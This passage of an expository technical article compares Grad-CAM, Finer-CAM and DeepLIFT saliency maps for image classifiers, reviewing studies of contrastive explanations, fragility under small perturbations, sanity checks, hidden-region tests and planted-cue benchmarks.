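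In real classifiers, the weights of two classes are never exactly proportional, but some pairs come close. Zhang and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for proportional lists of weights and 0 for unrelated ones. Most pairs of classes had low values, but a class typically had a few others with similar weights.

DeepLIFT has the same problem. A pixel's contribution to a class score is the sum of its contributions to the inputs of the last layer, each multiplied by the class's weight for that input. Classes with similar weights therefore get similar maps.

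Two classes with different weights can also get similar Grad-CAM maps if the relevant features all respond in the same place. On a 7 by 7 grid, a small bird's body and wing may share a cell, and no choice of weights can separate them.

Duplicate maps can still be faithful. If the blue body raises both scores, both maps should highlight it. But they don't explain why the classifier chose one species over the other.

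### Explaining the difference between two scores

Finer-CAM keeps Grad-CAM's procedure but changes the number it explains. Instead of the score y_c of class c, it explains

y_c − γ · y_d

where d is a similar class and γ sets the strength of the comparison. The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so the weight of feature map k becomes

αₖ(c, d) = αₖ(c) − γ · αₖ(d)

The method needs no photograph of the other species, because the classifier's weights for that class are enough.

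Suppose one feature map responds to the blue body and another to the wing, each with a response of 1 in its own cell. The weights below are invented, and γ is 0.6, Zhang and colleagues' default.

| | Body | Wing |
|---|---|---|
| Weight for Blue Grosbeak (c) | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Weight for Grandala (d) | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Finer-CAM weight | 1.0 − 0.6 · 1.0 = 0.4 | 0.8 − 0.6 · 0.1 = 0.74 |
| Grad-CAM map for c, rescaled | 1 | 0.8 |
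| Finer-CAM map, rescaled | 0.54 | 1 |

Both ordinary Grad-CAM maps are hottest on the body, but after the subtraction the wing is hottest. The body would disappear from the map if γ were 1, and setting γ to 0 gives ordinary Grad-CAM.

With γ between 0 and 1, the explanation covers both "why this class?" and "why this class and not that one?". At γ = 0.6, the explained number equals 0.4 · y_c + 0.6 · (y_c − y_d), so the first question gets 40% of the weight and the second gets 60%. The body therefore stays visible in the example, although it doesn't help distinguish the two species.

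Subtracting two finished Grad-CAM maps does not give the same result as Finer-CAM, because Grad-CAM has already set negative values to zero. Suppose the weighted sum in one cell is −0.2 for class c and −1.0 for class d. Both finished maps have a zero there, and so does their difference. Finer-CAM subtracts first, with class d's value multiplied by 0.6, and gets −0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4. It highlights the cell even though the cell counts against class c, because the cell counts even more against class d. A reader who takes a Finer-CAM map for ordinary evidence in favour of the class would misread that cell.

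### How much Finer-CAM improves the maps

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on five collections with similar-looking classes: two of birds and one each of cars, aircraft and fish. Each classifier was a linear layer trained on top of CLIP, a large pretrained vision model. By default, they averaged the weights from comparisons with the three most similar classes.

The main measure, the relative drop, is how much more the target class's probability falls than the similar class's when the highest-scored pixels are masked. If masking lowers the target class's probability from 0.8 to 0.5 and raises the similar class's from 0.1 to 0.2, the relative drop is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The table shows the results for Grad-CAM before and after adding the comparison.

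| Dataset | Relative drop with 5% of pixels masked (higher is better) | Area under the deletion curve (lower is better) | Share of the map inside the object's box (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds-525 | 0.174 → 0.192 | 0.079 → 0.076 | Not reported |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 0.101 → 0.112 | 0.024 → 0.024 | 0.582 → 0.629 |
| Cars | 0.055 → 0.060 | 0.024 → 0.024 | 0.561 → 0.565 |
| Aircraft | 0.097 → 0.113 | 0.039 → 0.039 | 0.608 → 0.614 |
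| FishVista | 0.177 → 0.193 | 0.037 → 0.039 | Not reported |

The relative drop improved on every dataset, but by less than 0.02. The ordinary deletion score improved on one dataset, stayed the same on three and got slightly worse on the fish dataset. When Zhang and colleagues replaced CLIP with another pretrained model, DINOv2, and applied the comparison to LayerCAM, the deletion score got worse on all five datasets.

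The Finer-CAM paper argues that the deletion score is unsuitable here because it ignores the similar class and covers the whole curve, when only the first few per cent of pixels matter for fine details. That is reasonable, since a method that explains a difference should do better on a measure of differences. But the paper also introduces the relative drop, and acknowledges that comparing with the second-ranked class optimises it directly. On Birds-525, that comparison raised the relative drop from 0.174, the result without any comparison, to 0.198. Comparing with the fourth-ranked class left it at 0.174. The results show that Finer-CAM does what its formula is designed to do, but they are weak evidence that its maps are more faithful in general.

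The method also depends on the classifier predicting the correct class. In the failures that Zhang and colleagues examined, Grad-CAM highlighted large areas outside the object, often because the classifier had predicted the wrong class, and the comparison did not help. CLIP correctly classified 95% of Birds-525 images but only 54% to 65% of images in the other four collections.

### Turning an 8 into a 3

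In 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues had already tested DeepLIFT by contrasting classes. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and it recognised 99.2% of the test images. They then used DeepLIFT to find which pixels to erase from an 8 so that the network would classify it as a 3 or a 6.

For each pixel, they subtracted its score for the target digit from its score for 8. They then erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels (20% of the image). Suppose the target is 3, and one pixel contributes 0.5 to "8" and 0.4 to "3", while another contributes 0.3 to "8" and −0.4 to "3". The differences are 0.1 and 0.7, so the second pixel would be erased first, although it is weaker evidence for 8.

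They measured the result as the change in the log-odds between the two digits. For a softmax classifier, these log-odds equal the difference between the two class scores. Over 1,000 images, DeepLIFT with the RevealCancel rule did better than gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. DeepLIFT did worse with the Rescale rule than with RevealCancel. Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient times input, which suggests that saturation is uncommon in this network.

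The task suits DeepLIFT in that erasing a pixel sets it to the background value, which is also the reference. This is exactly the change that DeepLIFT's scores describe. The test works only for conversions that remove ink. Turning a 3 into an 8 would require adding strokes on the left, where every pixel has the reference value and a DeepLIFT score of zero.

DeepLIFT's maps are easier to compare across classes than Grad-CAM's. Because DeepLIFT keeps negative values, subtracting one class's finished map from another's gives exactly the map for the difference between their scores. The values in this map sum to the change in that difference from the reference to the image.

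Shrikumar and colleagues suggest another contrast for softmax classifiers, in which the user subtracts a pixel's mean contribution over all n classes:

C′(x → c) = C(x → c) − (1/n) · Σⱼ C(x → j)

Adding the same amount to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a pixel that raises all scores equally should get no credit, and the subtraction reduces its credit to zero.

When there are many classes, subtracting the mean contribution across all of them hardly changes duplicate maps. Suppose there are 1,000 classes, and a patch of blue contributes 2 to "Blue Grosbeak", 2 to "Grandala" and nothing to the rest. The mean is 0.004, so the patch still scores 1.996 for both species. Removing what two classes share requires comparing those two classes directly.

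### Which question to ask

Eshghi and colleagues argue that for classes that look alike, the better question is often why the classifier chose this class over the closest alternative. Softmax supports this view because the ratio of two classes' probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores. Evidence that raises both scores equally therefore cannot affect which of the two classes is more probable.

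Contrasting two similar classes hides whatever they have in common, including shared mistakes. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, Grad-CAM highlighted the beach behind a bird, and Finer-CAM removed most of that highlighting because the similar species were associated with similar backgrounds. They count this as suppressing noise, but if the classifier relies on the beach, someone checking for such shortcuts needs to see it.

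The highlighted region also changes with the comparison class. Plain Grad-CAM highlighted the neck and chest of a yellow bird. Comparing the bird with each of three similar species moved the highlight to the wing, the head and the back respectively. All three maps may be right, but someone who sees only one could think the highlighted part distinguishes the bird from other species in general. Eshghi and colleagues say the remaining problem is how to choose the comparison class, since the method works best when that class is a real competitor.

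The ordinary map is therefore better for checking what the classifier relies on overall, while the contrast map is better for finding out what settled a close decision. A user doing both needs both maps, with the comparison class named on the contrast map.

### Changes too small to see

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed that two photographs that look the same and get the same label can have very different maps. They tested the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule on 512 ImageNet photographs that a small classifier, SqueezeNet, had labelled correctly.

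For each photograph, a program searched for a slightly altered copy with the same label but a different map. It could change each pixel value by at most 8, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255. One version of the search lowered the scores of the highest-ranked pixels, another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third moved the scores into a chosen region. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the third version moved the focus of all three kinds of map from the truck to a cloud above it.

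When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered each pixel value by 8, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scored pixels stayed in the top 1,000 under each of the three methods. The deliberate changes reduced the overlap much further. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three to manipulate.

The figure for random noise overstates how much the maps change. The top 1,000 pixels are only 2% of a 224 by 224 photograph, so two unrelated maps would share about 2% of them. On a scattered map, neighbouring specks can also swap ranks without a visible change. Ghorbani and colleagues found that random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact, while the deliberate changes moved it. Ordinary camera noise is therefore unlikely to move a DeepLIFT map from a truck to a cloud.

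#### Why small changes add up

Ghorbani and colleagues trace the problem to the large number of inputs. For example, a unit's input might be the sum of 150,528 pixel values, each weighted by 0.001 or −0.001. Changing every pixel value by 0.01 in the direction of its weight raises the sum by about 1.5. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the sum typically moves by only about 0.004. A deliberate change can therefore alter a unit's input substantially while every pixel stays almost the same.

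If there were only one such unit, all the gradients would grow or shrink by the same factor and the map would keep its pattern. A deep network combines many units, and the pattern changes when some gain influence and others lose it. Ghorbani and colleagues also found that the changes to an image that alter its map most usually point in a different direction from those that alter the prediction most, so a search can change one without changing the other.

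DeepLIFT's smooth handling of thresholds does not prevent this. In the earlier example of ReLU(a − b), an invisible change in brightness produced a strongly positive pixel beside a strongly negative one. Adding a bias of −0.01 would make the attributions change continuously instead of suddenly, but still very fast.

### Adding a constant to the input

In Ghorbani and colleagues' experiment, the altered photograph changes what happens inside the network, so a different map might be justified. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, removed that possibility. They trained a network on handwritten digits with brightness values from 0 to 1, and then made a second network for the same digits with values from −1 to 0. The second network has the same weights, and its first-layer biases cancel the shift:

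new bias = old bias − Σᵢ wᵢ · mᵢ

where mᵢ is the amount added to input i. Every hidden unit then has the same value in both networks, and so does every output.

The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation gave identical maps for both networks. Gradient times input did not, because the shifted pixel values enter the scores directly. Integrated Gradients gave identical maps when the reference was a black image, but different maps when it was all zeros.

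Kindermans and colleagues did not test DeepLIFT or Grad-CAM, but the formulas for both methods show what would happen. For DeepLIFT, take a classifier that computes 2a + b, where *a* is a white pixel and *b* is a black one. Subtracting 1 from both inputs and adding 3 to the bias leaves the output unchanged.

| Coding of the pixels | Input (a, b) | Reference | Contribution of a | Contribution of b |
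|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 0), black | 2 | 0 |
| −1 to 0 | (0, −1) | (0, 0), white | 0 | −1 |
| −1 to 0 | (0, −1) | (−1, −1), black | 2 | 0 |

The scores change only if the reference stays at zero, which means black in the first coding and white in the second. DeepLIFT's scores then correctly describe how the image differs from a white one instead of a black one. Users can avoid this change by choosing the reference as a picture and then converting it to the network's coding, instead of entering zeros. They cannot do this with gradient times input, which has no adjustable reference.

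Grad-CAM passes the test automatically because it uses only the responses and gradients at a late layer, which are the same in both networks. Many convolutional networks pad the image with zeros, which would also have to shift, so in those networks the match is exact only away from the borders.

Kindermans and colleagues also showed how someone could exploit the weakness. They added a faint drawing of a cat to every digit, instead of a constant grey level, and adjusted the biases to cancel it. The maps from gradient times input and from Integrated Gradients, even with a black reference, then showed a cat as the explanation for a digit. Adding the same drawing to the reference would fix Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, but the user would have to know the drawing was there.

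### How stable Grad-CAM is under noise

In *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026) trained VGG16, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network, on 80-class subsets of ImageNet. They saved 90 versions at different stages of training, with accuracies from about 10% to 80%, and measured how much the Grad-CAM maps changed when they slightly altered the images.

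VGG16's maps changed most, followed by ResNet50's, while ConvNeXt-Tiny's were the most stable. For VGG16 and ResNet50, the maps became much less stable as accuracy rose. The paper's abstract gives the opposite trend for ResNet50, but the detailed results support the one described here.

Göller and colleagues suggest that VGG16 relies on features that are sensitive to small changes. Their measurements of how concentrated the maps were point to a simpler possibility, that ConvNeXt-Tiny appears stable partly because its maps are diffuse. VGG16 had the most concentrated maps and ConvNeXt-Tiny the least, and the maps for VGG16 and ResNet50 became more concentrated with training. If all of a map's credit is in one cell and the hot spot moves by one cell, the old and new maps don't overlap. If the credit covers a 3 by 3 block, the same movement leaves two thirds of it in place.

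*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) tested maps for a detector of AI-generated pictures by adding a small amount of random noise to 184 images. The largest changes in the maps averaged between 0.91 and 1.09 for Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM++ and a version of Grad-CAM for transformers, and the paper concludes that the noise reordered the pixels almost arbitrarily. As a control, the paper included constant maps, which give the same scores whatever the image. Their change was zero, the best possible score, but the paper rightly doesn't count this as a virtue. The three real methods were no better than the constant maps at predicting how changes to the image would affect the output, so their instability can't be excused as a sign that they reflect the model closely.

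Bhavikatti and Stamp found a similar conflict in their malware classifiers. They compared eight ways of turning program files into images, and those that gave the most stable Grad-CAM maps tended to give the least faithful maps. The one with the most faithful maps ranked seventh for stability. Eight classifiers are too few to establish a general rule, but the result is another reason not to choose a method for its stability alone.

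#### Guarantees for individual pixels

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, offer a guarantee instead of a measurement. Their procedure adds random noise to the image many times, computes a map each time and records whether each pixel ranks in the top K per cent. If a pixel is on the same side of that line in a large enough share of the runs, the procedure certifies it as important or unimportant. Otherwise it leaves the pixel undecided. The certificate holds for all changes to the image smaller than

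R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ)

where σ is the strength of the noise, τ the required share of runs and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function.

The radius R is small compared with the changes that Ghorbani and colleagues allowed. With σ = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 and τ = 0.75, R is about 0.17. R limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so if all 150,528 values change equally, each can change by only about 0.0004, or roughly a tenth of one brightness level on a scale from 0 to 255. The earlier experiment allowed changes of 8 levels. The certificate also applies to the combined result of the noisy runs, not to the original map.

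Anani and colleagues compared 12 methods, including Grad-CAM but not DeepLIFT, on five ImageNet classifiers. RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation (an earlier method related to DeepLIFT) gave the best balance of stability, localisation and faithfulness.

### Whether similar images deserve similar maps

Ghorbani and colleagues conclude that the network itself is fragile. They do not claim that their results prove the methods wrong, since a gradient map measures how sensitive the network is at one exact input and may do so correctly for both the original and the altered photograph.

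A network that returns the larger of two numbers, *a* and *b*, shows when this defence works. It can compute max(a, b) as b + ReLU(a − b). The table gives the scores of *a* and *b*, relative to the reference (0, 0), for two nearly identical input pairs that both produce 5.01.

| Method | Scores at (5.01, 5) | Scores at (5, 5.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| DeepLIFT with Rescale | 5.01 and 0 | 0 and 5.01 |
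| DeepLIFT with RevealCancel | 2.51 and 2.50 | 2.50 and 2.51 |
| Shapley value | 2.51 and 2.50 | 2.50 and 2.51 |

The gradient reverses completely, which is correct because a tiny increase in the smaller input has no effect. The fair shares, or Shapley values, hardly change. A Shapley value is an average of differences between outputs, so it can change a lot only if the network's output changes a lot for some combination of actual and reference values. A method meant to divide up the output should therefore usually give similar images similar maps, as long as those combinations also have similar outputs. Rescale fails this requirement here and RevealCancel meets it. Ghorbani and colleagues tested only Rescale, so their results don't show whether RevealCancel would be more stable on photographs.

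Whether Grad-CAM gives similar maps for similar images depends on the network. In a standard ResNet, the weights at the last layer are fixed for each class, so the map for a class can change only if the feature maps change, although rescaling may exaggerate the change. In VGG, the gradients pass through the ReLUs of the fully connected layers and can change sharply even when the feature maps hardly change. This may be another reason why VGG16 had the least stable maps in Göller and colleagues' test.

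A real change inside the network may be irrelevant to the user. Ghorbani and colleagues describe a doctor who uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy. If an invisible change to the image moves the highlight to another part of the tissue, the doctor needs to know which part supports the diagnosis. An accurate measurement of sensitivity to tiny changes does not show this.

Occlusion can help distinguish the cases. In the truck example, one could cover the cloud in both the original and the altered photograph and run the classifier on each. If covering the cloud lowered the score for "trailer truck" only in the altered photograph, the new map would reflect a real change in what the classifier relied on. If covering it made no difference in either photograph, the cloud was probably not evidence for the truck, even if the map showed the gradient accurately.

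## Whether the maps depend on what the classifier has learned

Nobody can tell by looking at a heat map whether it reflects what the classifier computes. A neat map may get its shape almost entirely from the photograph, and a map of scattered specks may be accurate. Researchers therefore change the network's weights, the part of the image it can use or the cue it has to learn, for example, and check whether the map responds as it should. Several of the best-known studies tested only one of Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT, or neither, but the methods' formulas often imply the missing results.

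### Replacing the weights with random numbers

Adebayo and colleagues proposed the simplest check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The tester computes a map, replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, and computes the map again. If the map stays the same, it cannot depend on what the network learned. Testers usually randomise the last layer first, then work back layer by layer towards the input.

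Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, ran this check on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, comparing the maps using SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that is 1 for identical images. Randomising only the last layer left the Guided Backpropagation maps unchanged. That layer determines which class the network chooses, so these maps cannot explain the choice. Six other methods that replace the gradient with their own backward rules also failed, including common versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). DeepLIFT was the only method of this kind to pass.

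Sixt and colleagues did not run the check on Grad-CAM, but *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) notes that Grad-CAM passed Adebayo and colleagues' checks. Grad-CAM should pass on a standard ResNet, because randomising the final layer turns its map into a random mixture of the same feature maps.

The check can expose a bad method, but passing it does not show that a method divides credit correctly. A program that scrambled the weights into random pixel scores would also pass, since new weights would give new scores.

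The similarity measure can also understate or overstate how much a map has changed. Two DeepLIFT maps may look alike only because the texture of the same photograph shows through in both. Conversely, randomising the last layer sometimes only reversed the sign of an LRP map, which an ordinary comparison would have counted as a large change. Sixt and colleagues therefore compared both the map and its negative with the original and kept the higher similarity. They also found a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that had left the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical for the early layers, though Guided Backpropagation still failed without the bug.

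### How a backward pass can forget the class

Sixt and colleagues also proved why so many methods fail. Many of them pass only positive credit backwards, so each layer acts as a matrix of non-negative shares, and the backward pass multiplies these matrices together. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which returns the same pattern whatever the input. Only the pattern's overall size or sign can still vary, and rescaling the map removes differences in size.

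Two units per layer are enough to show the effect. In the left half of the table, each unit passes 60% of its credit to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other unit in that layer. In the right half, one of the two 40% connections is −40% instead. Class A starts with all its credit on the first unit, and class B starts with all its credit on the second.

| Layers passed | A, positive only | B, positive only | A, one negative | B, one negative |
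|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.4 | −0.4, 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 | 0.20, 0.48 | −0.48, 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.504, 0.496 | 0.496, 0.504 | −0.07, 0.37 | −0.37, −0.07 |

The two classes have almost the same pattern after three layers when the shares are positive, but their patterns stay as different as they were at the start with the negative connection.

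To measure this in real networks, Sixt and colleagues replaced the credit at a late layer with random numbers and passed these back through the network. They did this with five sets of random numbers for each of 200 images, then calculated the cosine similarity of the results. The similarity reached at least 0.99 for nearly all the modified rules, but DeepLIFT did not converge.

This is another cause of duplicate maps, separate from the similar class weights that make Grad-CAM maps of two bird species look alike. One LRP variant gave nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph. Sixt and colleagues think the problem went unnoticed partly because most ImageNet photographs show a single kind of object, which leaves no second class to compare.

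### Why DeepLIFT escapes

DeepLIFT's Linear rule keeps the sign of each weight. Positive credit that passes through a negative weight becomes negative, and can become positive again in the next layer. The backward pass therefore multiplies matrices with mixed signs, as it does for the ordinary gradient, so the theorem doesn't apply.

Sixt and colleagues tested this explanation by altering DeepLIFT to keep positive and negative credit separate, so that neither could affect the other. The altered version converged like the other methods, which is good evidence that DeepLIFT avoids convergence because it mixes the two. Including negative credit is not always enough, though, since a common LRP variant that includes some still converged.

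Grad-CAM should also avoid this problem, because it uses the ordinary gradient and computes it only through the layers after the last feature maps. Sixt and colleagues argue this but did not test it. Guided Grad-CAM avoids the problem only partly, because its fine lines come from Guided Backpropagation.

A method that the theorem does not cover can pass information about the class to the pixels, but is not guaranteed to. Sixt and colleagues compared maps for the correct class with maps for a random class and found similarities between 0.4 and 0.8 even for the methods that had not converged. Some of that similarity may be faithful, because classes share evidence, and some may come from the photograph.

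### Hiding part of the image from the classifier

A stricter test is to apply the method to a network that provably cannot use part of the image. Any credit the map assigns to that part is a mistake, so the test doesn't require guessing what the correct map would be.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues built such a network from VGG-16. They removed the last pooling step, which left feature maps of 14 by 14 cells, and permanently set to zero all weights connecting the bottom nine rows of cells to the first fully connected layer. Each cell depends on a wide area of the image, so the top five rows still use some of the photograph below them. Only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, cannot affect the network's output.

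They trained the network on ImageNet with these weights fixed at zero. Its top-1 accuracy on the test images was 66.5%, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the block. They suggest the drop was small because objects in ImageNet photographs are usually near the centre.

They then made two sets of 100 test images. Each image had one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the hidden part. For the first set, they joined strips from two ImageNet photographs. For the second, they used an image generator to produce pictures of one animal on top of another.

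The table shows how strongly several methods highlighted the hidden part. The score is the L2 norm of the map values in the hidden part, as a percentage of the L2 norm of the whole map.

| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Because the score uses squares, 22.7 corresponds to about 5% of the map's total squared value, not 22.7% of the credit. A map with the same colour everywhere would score about 49, so Grad-CAM favoured the visible part. But it still put easily noticeable colour on an animal that could not have affected the answer.

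This happens because Grad-CAM averages the gradients, which gives a response in the hidden rows the same weight as one in the visible rows. HiResCAM skips the averaging and gives the hidden rows exactly zero. However, its maps are blank over the bottom 61% of the image, even though more than half of that area is visible to the network. The evidence there reaches the network through cells in higher rows, and the map colours those cells instead.

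#### What the theorem adds

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also analyzed a much simpler network, with one convolutional layer, max pooling and one linear layer. Its filters and weights are random, except that the weights for the lower half of the image are zero. They proved that if the network has more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's value in a cell, averaged over many random choices of the weights, is above zero whenever the cell's patch of the image is not completely black. This holds even for cells in the lower half.

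The theorem is weaker than it may seem. In a random network, the weighted sum in any cell is as likely to be negative as positive, and Grad-CAM sets the negative sums to zero, so the average has to be positive. The theorem does not imply that a particular network will produce colour in a particular hidden cell. It also does not apply to networks after training, so the experiment with the trained VGG is the stronger evidence.

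Few real classifiers have a blocked region, and the fault does not arise at the last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet. The experiment therefore shows a real weakness of Grad-CAM on networks like VGG, but its numbers should not be applied to other networks.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues did not try DeepLIFT, but it would pass their test. Every path from a hidden pixel to the class score goes through a weight of zero, and DeepLIFT's Linear rule multiplies by that weight, so the pixel's score is exactly zero.

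### Planting the only useful cue

The opposite approach is to give the classifier a cue it has to use. Adding a watermark to one class is not enough, because a network can ignore the watermark and use the birds instead. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found this problem in an earlier benchmark of dogs and birds in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* The benchmark's designers had assumed the network would rely on the background, but a network trained on the same images could reach high accuracy from either the animals or the background alone.

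The researchers took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned the labels at random, so that the birds no longer predicted the label. They then altered only the photographs with a positive label, using one of five alterations: a watermark, blurring around the edges, a darker centre, a stripe of shifted colours or a stripe of noise. A network can do better than chance on new photographs only by using the alteration, so one that is right more than 95% of the time must depend on it almost entirely.

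They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks in this way, and 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. For those 70, they measured the share of each map's total absolute value that fell in the area where the alteration could appear. They included this area in unaltered photographs too, because the absence of a watermark is also a clue.

Ideally, the share would be close to 100%. None of the five methods tested, which included Grad-CAM, consistently came close. GradientSHAP, a relative of Integrated Gradients, did best, averaging 69% when the area covered 40% of the image. The methods usually detected a watermark better when its presence was the clue than when its absence was. For most methods, the share rose only slightly or irregularly as training went on and the networks came to rely more on the alteration. Making the alteration more visible helped consistently only for GradientSHAP with watermarks.

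The standard of 100% is too strict for Grad-CAM. ResNet-34 has a final grid of 7 by 7 cells. Suppose the alteration is a vertical stripe one cell wide, and Grad-CAM puts all its credit on that column. Enlarging the grid spreads the colour into the neighbouring columns, and only 75% of it stays inside the stripe. Grad-CAM's remaining errors probably come from the grid and from the wide area of the image that each cell depends on. They cannot come from averaging the gradients, since Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM on this network.

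A second objection, which applies to every method, is that accuracy depends only on which class scores highest, while the maps explain the score of one class. Suppose the watermark adds 10 to the positive score and irrelevant feathers add or subtract 1. The feathers never change the answer, so accuracy is perfect, but a faithful map would still give them about 9% of the credit. Zhou, Booth and colleagues argue that such distractions are small in networks this accurate. That is true of their effect on the answers, but not necessarily of their effect on the scores.

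DeepLIFT was not tested. Its scores would sum to the correct total, but the test sums absolute values, so scattered positive and negative scores outside the area would count against it even if they cancelled out.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues recommend that before developers use a map to inspect a real classifier, they train another classifier that has to use a known cue and check that the map highlights it. This is sensible advice because the test can use the same type of network, kind of image and size of cue as the real task.

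They also criticise a popular alternative, which is to remove the highest-scored pixels from the training images, train a new network, and conclude that the map missed the important pixels if accuracy stays high. But the new network may have learned to use a different cue that was just as good, which is likely when evidence is redundant.

### Visible watermarks and bright pixels

A planted cue can be easy to find because it is important to the classifier or because it stands out in the picture. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate these two reasons.

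One experiment used 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and a pale, translucent watermark. In one training set, the watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped distinguish them. In another, it appeared on half of each and gave no information about the class. A third set had no watermarks. The researchers trained networks on each set and computed maps for the same test photographs with and without the watermark.

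The networks trained with the useful watermark did rely on it. Clark and colleagues measured performance as the probability that a network ranks a random photograph of one class above a random photograph of the other. These networks scored 0.92 when the watermark still indicated the class and 0.79 when it appeared equally often on cats and dogs. The networks trained with the useless watermark scored 0.89 on both kinds of test set. If the maps showed what a network had learned, they should differ a lot between these two groups.

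The maps hardly differed between the three groups. In each group, the average pixel in the watermark got about twice as much credit as the average pixel in the image. Without the watermark, the same area got about the average amount. The presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, depending on the method, while whether the network had learned to treat the watermark as useful or useless explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, also highlighted the watermark.

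A second experiment, with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, changed the brightness of the whole picture. Four of the five methods gave more credit to the brightness channel when the photographs were brighter, whether or not brightness had been a clue in training.

#### How far this extends to Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT

Clark and colleagues tested Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and two variants of LRP. They did not test Grad-CAM or DeepLIFT.

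The results probably apply to DeepLIFT, whose scores are usually close to those of Integrated Gradients. One of the two LRP variants is also similar, because on ReLU networks it is close to gradient times input. These methods all multiply by the pixel value or by its difference from a reference, and Clark and colleagues found evidence that this multiplication matters. When they reversed the brightness scale, so that 0 meant white, GradientSHAP and this LRP variant assigned less credit to the watermark than before, as did Integrated Gradients for the networks trained with watermarks.

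The DeepLIFT formula predicts the same reversal. Suppose the watermark raises a pixel's brightness from 0.3 to 0.8. With a black reference, the difference from the reference grows from 0.3 to 0.8, so the score more than doubles if the multiplier stays the same. On the reversed scale, where zero means white, the pixel goes from 0.7 to 0.2. If the user still enters zeros as the reference, the score falls to less than a third. Converting the black reference to the new scale prevents this, but bright pixels then score higher again.

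The link is weaker for Grad-CAM because Grad-CAM multiplies by late feature maps, not by the pixels. Those feature maps may still respond strongly to sharp edges. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theorem, the guaranteed minimum for a cell also grows with the brightness of its patch, so visual prominence affects Grad-CAM in an untrained network, but it is unknown whether this effect persists after training.

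#### Whether the watermark deserved credit

Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores depend far more on prominence than on what a network has learned. Their measure makes this conclusion look stronger than it is. They took absolute values, so two watermark pixels that contribute 5 and −5 count as 10, although their contributions cancel out. DeepLIFT's guarantee applies to the signed total, which this measure discards.

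A watermark can affect the output even when it carries no information about the class. The networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean photographs but 0.85 when most dogs and few cats had one. A map that is faithful to the model should show the effect of this unfamiliar feature. Clark and colleagues expect a good map to mark features that are informative about the class, which is a different requirement, because a faithful map can also mark a useless or harmful feature.

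A user who sees a watermark highlighted in one of these maps still cannot conclude that the network learned it as a shortcut. Running the classifier on many photographs of both classes, with and without the watermark, would show whether the watermark shifts its predictions toward one class.

### Larger models and better-placed maps

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tested whether larger networks, which often classify better, also produce better maps. They compared 11 models, from about 7 million to 303 million parameters, on pet photographs and two collections of chest X-rays. They included Grad-CAM and four other methods, but not DeepLIFT.

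Their first measure is the share of the highest-scored pixels that fall inside an outline drawn by a person, counting as many pixels as the outline contains. A random map would on average score the share of the image that the outline covers. The table shows this chance level alongside the Grad-CAM results for six of the models. Both vision transformers (ViTs) had been pretrained on other photographs, while the other four models started from random weights.

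| Model (parameters) | Pets | COVID-19 X-rays | Pneumothorax X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (11 million) | 0.368 | 0.258 | 0.014 |
| ResNet-101 (43 million) | 0.411 | 0.253 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet-121 (7 million) | 0.383 | 0.221 | 0.024 |
| DenseNet-201 (18 million) | 0.368 | 0.323 | 0.017 |
| ViT-B/16 (86 million) | 0.313 | 0.195 | 0.009 |
| ViT-L/16 (303 million) | 0.315 | 0.203 | 0.016 |
| Chance level | about 0.30 | about 0.18 | about 0.014 |

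Model size made no consistent difference. ResNet-101 did better than ResNet-18 on pets but not on the X-rays, and DenseNet-201 did better than DenseNet-121 on only one of the three image collections. The largest model was barely above chance on all three. Pretraining ResNet-50 on ImageNet raised its Grad-CAM score on pets from 0.373 to 0.458, more than any increase in size did, but left its score on the pneumothorax images at 0.017.

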